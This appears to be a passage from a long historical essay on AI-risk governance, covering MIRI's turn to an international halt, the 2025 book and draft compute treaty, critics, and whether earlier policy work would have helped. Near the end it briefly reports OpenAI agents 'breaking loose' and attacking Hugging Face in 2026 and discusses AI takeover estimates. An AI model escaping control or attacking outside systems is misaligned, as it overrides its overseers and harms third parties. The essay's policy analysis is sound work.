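Bourgon gave several reasons. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of the staff had expected, which made it more plausible that AGI would need few or no further ideas. Policymakers and the public had also reacted more reasonably than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum,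 the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought doomsday was.

A widely read article and a polite hearing are weak evidence that governments will give up a valuable technology, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

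Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI would do more good in the long run through research, including work on safety standards that regulators could use. She also hoped to persuade laboratories and scientific advisers rather than count on much regulation in the next one to three years. But MIRI's aim, according to its communications strategy, was now to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

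### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). The book argues that AI is dangerous, tells a story about how a disaster might happen, and discusses what to do, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thought MIRI was betting that the public was tired of carefully tested messages and would respond to a blunt one. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody "has to say what's actually happening and then see how the world responds".

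Soares proposed a political remedy in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He said the United States and China should treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough to keep any company or other state from reaching superintelligence. He compared the present to a bus heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but the passengers should stop it before they argue about how likely that is.

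### What the draft agreement bans

Two months after the book came out, MIRI's governance team published the draft treaty that Barnett later summarised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council. The main rules are below. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

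| Activity | Rule | How other states would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Inspectors confirm that the developer uses only approved methods |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free | No checks |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities | Intelligence agencies, supply records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections |
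| Research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the checks | Banned | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence |

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AIs, and developers could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. But nobody could train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

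The limit on unmonitored chips fits the limit on training fairly well. A small team could not, in practice, break the ban with sixteen chips, which at the speed assumed earlier would need almost six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It could quietly break the approval rule, though, because the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about three weeks.

That margin depends on the ban on research, because better methods would soon let the same sixteen chips do much more. Scher and colleagues also feared a sudden improvement, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. They wrote that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argued that without this ban inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers.

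Members would first enforce the agreement by restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. If a project still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, they would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt it. The overview doesn't name those means, but it compares them to past interventions against states that broke arms agreements.

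The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, an expert consensus that the methods work, and a single project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognised that the political will was lacking, so they proposed starting with measures to build trust and openness between states.

They also explained why a halt by only one or two countries would not be enough. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others do the same, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

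### Is the change consistent?

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that strategies requiring everyone to cooperate were unworkable, and a worldwide halt seems to be such a strategy. But the draft treaty needs only two governments to agree at first, if they can then persuade or force everyone else to comply.

This is possible only because the leading AIs need so many chips. In the small-team scenario, where teams used cheap hardware, no coalition could have been sure of finding every team. MIRI kept that scenario's sudden jump, but the treaty depends on the scenario being wrong about small teams with cheap hardware. Bourgon did not list the growing need for compute among the developments that changed MIRI's mind, but the change would have made little sense without it.

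MIRI still thought that AI with human-level breadth would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in its position statement, *The Problem*. They gave the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best.

Any explanation also has to account for Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that outlawing AI research would leave it to fringe groups and rogue states, which would care less about safety. Suppose a careful team has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of making its AI safe if it does, while any careless team's AI is fatal. Humanity's chance of survival is then 30%. Now suppose governments try a ban that has a 10% chance of holding. If it fails, most careful teams have quit, and the chance that a careful one finishes first falls to 20%. Humanity's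 chance of survival becomes 10% + (90% × 20% × 50%), or 19%, so trying the ban makes things worse.

But if a careful team has only a 2% chance of making its AI safe, humanity's chance is 1.2% without the ban and about 10% with it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Yudkowsky could keep his old argument and reach the opposite conclusion by changing only his estimate of what a careful team could do.

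He also kept his low opinion of officials. A footnote to the 2024 strategy warned that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to move forward. Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on copying human brains into computers or making people more intelligent, because officials could judge success in those fields more easily. He and Yudkowsky both thought people should leave alignment to the more intelligent successors this work would produce.

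This distrust makes it hard to decide when the treaty's halt should end. Hibbard could propose chip controls in 2003 because counting chips requires no theory of how minds work, but somebody needs such a theory to judge whether the alignment methods work. Scher and colleagues would rely on a consensus of experts, but governments losing money on idle data centres would have a strong reason to declare one too early.

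### Enforcement and war

Under the draft, someone could break the agreement with about 100 hidden H100s, which cost some $3 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. This would not necessarily endanger anyone, since GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute and caused no catastrophe. Soares told Exame that training a leading AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to hide. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small clusters without much danger, as long as methods stayed roughly as they are.

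Scher and colleagues argued that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Voluntary registration would not work either, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

They accepted other weaknesses in the agreement. Because the chips would still exist, a country that left might be able to build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. They thought fewer governments would agree to destroy the chips, though doing so would give the other countries perhaps a decade's warning. Governments might also fear a secret project so much that they abandoned the agreement and raced to build a superintelligence themselves.

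War is the more serious worry. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* read the *TIME* article as a call for governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even on nuclear powers, and saw this as a warning about moral reasoning that lets a big enough goal justify anything. Scher and colleagues' account of the risks implies a reply, since they expected humanity to survive most of the catastrophes AI might bring, including wars, but thought a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave no survivors.

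The reply works only for people who are already confident of that outcome. A government that thinks extinction unlikely would be risking nuclear war over a danger it doubts. A treaty that includes both the United States and China lowers the risk of war, since they would mostly be enforcing it against weaker states. But if one of them cheats, the other must choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the project finish.

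Some critics also feared that a treaty would give governments too much power over their citizens. Scher and colleagues admitted that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argued that without the agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to someone who would prefer lighter rules, such as licences, to either outcome.

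### How strong is the evidence?

Shariatmadari (2025), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the *Guardian*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He also noted that the book does not represent the scientific consensus. But he wrote that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the argument.

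Others attacked the theory itself. Kraus argued, as his title indicates, that the case rested on unsettled questions. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, argued that the book's case is unfalsifiable (*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If he is right, years of harmless AI are little evidence against his view, so it is hard to test without taking the risk he warns about.

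One reader of the 2024 strategy objected that only ten to twenty people had worked on alignment with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and then progress came suddenly. One writer replying on MIRI's side was willing to assume that nobody would solve alignment in time, but acknowledged that they would otherwise be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

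Soares and his colleagues often rely on a weaker claim. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares wrote that many AI researchers now accept at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argued that even a 10% risk should be enough to make governments act, since nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against much smaller risks.

A 10% chance is enough to justify expensive measures, but it doesn't show that a decades-long halt is the best one. At 10%, a careful project would probably succeed, and governments might do more good by making every project careful. The case for banning all projects depends on Yudkowsky's much higher figure.

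### The second half of 2026

In the summer of 2026, there was something a little like the worsening series of AI disasters that Yudkowsky had not expected in 2013. In a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents did far less damage than the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind, but politicians noticed them.

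On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and commit the country to seeking an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* described both as signs of growing momentum. He runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, so he had reason to be encouraging, and introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. He rejected the AI companies' proposal to "pace" development because it would still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly.

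In an interview published on 21 October, Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He wanted governments to stop training of general-purpose AI but let researchers continue work on uses such as cancer research.

Christiano, who had argued in 2014 that clear communication could prevent a decisive advantage, now put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) favoured slowing down at once, rather than MIRI's long halt, so that governments and companies would have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. He also explains in his lectures why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Scher and colleagues had already replied to plans for pausing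 later, arguing that limits on training would no longer be enough once somebody had trained an AI that could automate much of AI research.

That point may be close. In November, Jurkovic (2026) argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence might arrive in early 2028 if nobody slowed it down, based on an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. He thought most non-technical people working on AI safety were pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He recommended pressing the laboratories to pause by themselves within six to twelve months, lobbying California, or lobbying Washington if a much worse incident occurred. His recommendations did not include an international treaty.

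Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about political movements in 2006. Soares does not think there are decades left to negotiate, but he answers that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis. This is a reason to have a draft treaty ready, but inspectors, chip registers and trust between rival armies take longer to establish than a treaty takes to draft.

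## What did the early neglect cost?

AI soon became a serious political subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people in the field began to ask what they had lost by neglecting governance. Some regret not using the earlier years to train experts and draft laws. Others blame habits of secrecy and of talking mainly to powerful people, or think outsiders distrust the movement because it once hoped to settle humanity's future with one small team.

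Nearly all the evidence is weak, because it consists of insiders' opinions, many from internet forums, given after they knew how events had turned out. It can show what they regret, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

### What insiders regret

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is the most systematic collection of these opinions. For it, one interviewer asked 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe and what might prevent one. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

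Three of the 17 respondents said the movement had underestimated what it could achieve through public support and policy. Jamie Bernardi blamed mistrust of governments and too little faith that people can coordinate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. By comparison, nine complained about overreliance on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and eight thought the movement was too insular.

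Three may be an undercount, because the interviewer did not raise every theme with every respondent. But nobody asked what neglecting policy had cost, and the respondents would not have agreed on a better policy. Three thought calling for a pause was a mistake, and one favoured it.

The sample also has gaps, which the interviewer described in the introduction to *Big Picture AI Safety*. The interviewer sought a range of opinions and backgrounds but favoured senior people who were easy to reach. Everyone interviewed took AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Many respondents criticised MIRI, but none of the MIRI staff the interviewer approached was available. They could have explained whether they had overlooked policy or considered and rejected it. One reader also thought the 17 interviewees were too close to Open Philanthropy, which had called regulation premature in 2015.

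### Was anyone ready in 2023?

In 2023, someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years asked on the site why the community had not spent the previous decade preparing for the public to notice AI risk. The reader's examples were media training, simple explanations for every audience, contacts in government and bumper stickers. The reader later added that the question relied on hindsight.

Several people replied that there had been too few of them. One had worked at FHI, where in about 2019 colleagues saw that researchers worried about extinction and researchers worried about AI's present harms were likely to quarrel in public. They had practical ideas for preventing this, such as helping people from each side attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. FHI had dozens of such topics, and each got about a fifth of one junior person's week. Senior staff were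 busy with projects such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The commenter still thought this had been the better use of senior staff's time, partly because people at the United Nations had read the book.

Others described the lack of public outreach as a choice. One wrote that people around MIRI and LessWrong had resisted the idea of a campaign to persuade the masses. Another said that the movement's thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a wide audience. If so, the community partly caused its own shortage of people by turning volunteers away from this work.

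A commenter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said they had moved from technical research to public outreach during 2022 because they expected a flood of interest. This suggests that someone could see the change coming, though only about a year ahead, and the evidence is the commenter's own account. Another commenter, who worked at an AI company, had expected the subject to become mainstream, but not so suddenly. With more warning, this commenter would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready.

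The reader also assumed that work not mentioned on LessWrong hadn't happened. One commenter, who had spent about eighteen months in Washington, knew between ten and twenty people there who worked mainly on AI policy, and had met about a hundred. Most had started before 2022, and they held ordinary jobs in government and think tanks. The commenter counted limits on China's supply of AI chips among the policy successes.

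Lists of demands also turned out to be fairly easy to write. The FLI report *Policymaking in the Pause*, which followed the 2023 letter, made seven recommendations, including mandatory outside audits, limits on access to computing power, national AI agencies, and liability for harm. A one-line recommendation is far from a law, but a lack of recommendations is easier to fix than a lack of experts to run an agency.

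Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI writer of the same surname) drew a more optimistic lesson from that year. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), published two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, he argued that society would probably take AI safety seriously. He thinks governments regulate frightening new technologies by default, though not always wisely, so he wanted people to worry less about whether governments would regulate AI and more about whether they would do it well.

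If Barnett is right, the early neglect did little harm, because governments acted anyway. Some who replied credited earlier work for that action. One pointed out that an index of think tanks working on AI ranked FHI and FLI above Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute. Another distrusted the index but thought that years of groundwork had let respected researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio study the arguments and speak openly. On this view, more groundwork would have achieved more. The 2023 response doesn't show which view is right, because both the groundwork and ChatGPT came before it.

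One sceptic replied that the promised action might still be delayed, watered down or diverted to lesser risks. Less than fifteen months after Biden signed his order, President Trump revoked it. Governments responded faster than many people had feared, but the American response did not last.

### The cost of planning to act alone

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer, had argued since 2004 against the plan to build a Friendly AI first. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) claimed that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He thought a small team could never have been confident enough that it had found every hidden danger, and that most of the world would not have trusted the team if they had known about it. He also blamed the plan for drawing others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race, and for making it hard for advocates of a halt to attract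 attention and money.

Some of Dai's evidence about the race concerns Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through Yudkowsky.

One commenter, who described the reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, separated two decisions that Dai had treated as one. Yudkowsky tried to build a Friendly AI, and he also told a great many people that AI would be immensely important. The talks and introductions were part of the publicity, and the Institute could have pursued either the publicity or the Friendly AI project without the other. The commenter doubted that DeepMind's founders wanted to beat MIRI to superintelligence, and guessed that they had expected MIRI to fail.

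This reply weakens both Dai's case and the case for starting the governance campaign earlier. In 2004, Dai himself wanted the Institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". That would also have spread the idea that AI could be immensely powerful, and a public campaign for regulation would have spread it further. If publicity sped up the race, an earlier campaign might have done so too.

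Dai had less evidence that the plan crowded out other ideas, such as making people more intelligent before anyone built advanced AI. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI had discouraged work on that alternative, but said he had no direct evidence.

People also disputed whether MIRI had meant to act alone. A commenter who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade remembered a different strategy, which was to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. After this discussion, Dai changed his description of the plan from building an AI "to take over the world" to building a "world-altering" one. Yudkowsky's secretive plan of January 2000 supports Dai's account, but by 2017 MIRI was hoping to help whichever project came first. People who joined at different times therefore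 had good reason to remember different plans.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how AI safety people mostly played an "inside game", working behind the scenes. Several of the 17 interviewees thought this had gone too far. Ajeya Cotra, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, thought groups such as MIRI had been too secretive about their research. Richard Ngo thought the movement concentrated too much on raising money, gaining influence in companies and governments, and keeping information private. He said outsiders find it hard to tell this from a deliberate attempt to gain power. He wanted people in the movement to earn legitimacy by being open and competent.

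A 2026 retrospective, *What just happened*, makes a related complaint about courting famous people. The writer, who joined DeepMind in 2018, observes that Musk and Altman responded to warnings about AI by starting OpenAI, nearly the opposite of what the people warning them wanted. But the writer doesn't wish the movement had lobbied for more laws, arguing that politics is so adversarial that most attempts to govern AI could easily backfire, and that the only reliable aim is to build justified trust between rivals such as the United States and China.

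The claim that the public distrusts the movement has little support. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had supported research on AI risk, collapsed in November 2022. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter thought the scandal had seriously hurt the movement's standing with insiders, but another suspected that ordinary people neither knew nor cared about the connection. Ngo's outsiders were mostly people who followed the subject closely. None of these writers offered a survey showing that the public had heard of the old plan, let alone turned against regulation because of it.

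### What could people have done, and when?

The cost depends on the date, because the people, the money and the evidence changed a great deal between 2000 and 2022.

Between 2000 and 2008 the cost was probably small. Officials had no dangerous system to look at, and the Institute was a few people with very little money. An early law might also have been bad. Hibbard later withdrew the main requirement in his draft. The draft's threshold would now cover a single AI chip, and its exemptions might still be in dispute in court.

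Still, a few lawyers and engineers could have kept developing his idea for chip controls by working out how a certificate built into a chip would function and who would issue it. The idea wouldn't have persuaded many people before researchers found that AI needed huge numbers of chips, so the main loss in these years was a set of notes that would have been useful later.

From 2009 to 2014 the circle could have done more. FHI had Oxford's name, the Institute ran a yearly summit that attracted business leaders, and Shulman and Armstrong had begun to study treaties. Defenders point out that officials had no reason to listen before about 2014. One commenter in the 2023 discussion wrote that the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person for fifteen years, with no sign of change. That is a good reason not to have lobbied for a law in those years.

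But people could have started learning about treaties, inspections and legislation before officials were interested. If expertise takes about ten years, as Yudkowsky believed, someone who began in 2010 would have been ready in 2020, before ChatGPT, while someone who began in 2018, when GovAI published its research agenda, would not be ready until 2028. FHI was better placed than the Institute to train such people, and it would have needed only a handful. They might have backed the wrong policies, since nobody yet knew how much computing power AI would take, but they would have known how a ministry works.

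Neglecting governance probably did the most avoidable harm between 2015 and 2022, when Open Philanthropy had the money, GovAI had the researchers, and OpenAI's figures had shown how quickly the use of computing power was growing. At least some officials would already listen to someone with the right background. Jason Matheny co-chaired the group that wrote the American government's strategic plan for AI research in 2016, and in 2018 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

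People in the movement nevertheless had reasons to ask for little. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects several, some from the blogger Scott Alexander. The reasons include Yudkowsky's old objection to bans, that reckless developers would get there first, and the worry that criticism might discourage only the more careful companies. These are serious objections to a slowdown by one country or company, but they don't apply to preparing a licensing law, training its inspectors or finding out whether China would accept the same rules, because none of these slows anyone down until a government acts.

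A commenter on *Our current big stupid* thought that even after ChatGPT, governance researchers still worked mostly on what was already politically acceptable. There were few serious discussions of what to propose if alarm and political will grew. The researchers had some excuse, because they could not know which of many possible futures to prepare for. But they had spent years thinking about sudden changes in AI, so a sudden change in opinion should not have been hard to imagine. A small group could have drafted bills for two or three different futures, even though most of the bills would have gone unused.

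None of this shows that a better-prepared movement would have done better. It might have produced a law that survived the change of president in 2025, or given the companies more time to organise against one. Anyone who blames the early thinkers for today's dangers also has to explain why more powerful people, who never read their work, would have acted sooner if those thinkers had worked on governance.

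### What was in place in 2026?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union was three weeks from gaining its strongest powers over the companies that make such systems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

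The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so these powers took more than five years to arrive. At that pace, a law proposed in 2018 would have taken full effect in 2023. But the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added later, and a 2018 proposal would probably have left them out too. An earlier start would still have given Europe an AI regulator whose duties legislators could extend.

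The American response was much faster and much weaker. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an agreement on 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Four days before the signing, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue lets the two governments negotiate, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

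Fifteen years of preparation might not have changed this. Both governments were reacting to events, and both had enough written advice. On one account, they lacked the will to use it. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post written by the head of a think tank shortly before the July attack, argued that many useful safety measures were already known, but companies had not adopted them and governments had not required them. One example was screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The writer asked readers to discount the argument because the think tank does the kind of advocacy the post recommends.

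By one estimate, about 500 people were working on the governance side of AI safety, in roughly 45 organisations. By comparison, the United Nations climate talks had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025. The United States had about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. Some of this imbalance arose because members of the AI safety movement saw themselves as researchers, although climate campaigners have also had decades longer to organise.

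According to the post, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, with the number doubling about every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent, because growth from five members to 40 over about forty months is one doubling roughly every thirteen months. At that slower pace, starting a year earlier would have roughly doubled the number by 2026. But the count begins just after ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have started the growth, and campaigners could not have changed its release date.

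Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, also thinks that most politicians have never heard of the danger. Alfour created ControlAI's plan for lobbying legislators, so he too is arguing for his own kind of work. He complains that most AI policy organisations behave as if they had already explained the risk and now had to be careful not to seem extreme. If he is right, they are still protecting their respectability even though the subject no longer seems as absurd to outsiders as it once did.

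There are two main objections to more advocacy. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty action would lock in bad rules. Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can lead frightened people to start new AI companies, as Musk and Altman did. Both objections are reasons to have worked out good proposals early, which few people did before 2015.

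Officials have also learned more from events than from campaigners. The think-tank head accepted that Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of cyberattacks, had perhaps done more to make politicians aware of that danger than every campaign group combined. But in the writer's meetings with ministers' staff, officials became concerned only about cyberattacks, and some asked if the whole thing was hype. This is one person's account of private meetings, but it is what we would expect if nobody had prepared officials to see a cyberattack as a sign of a larger problem.

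The writer also described a joint submission that around ten organisations recently made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for strict limits on AI. The organisations were afraid that officials would stop reading if the document named a danger the officials did not believe in. The final text didn't mention any specific risk, and the writer's think tank refused to sign it.
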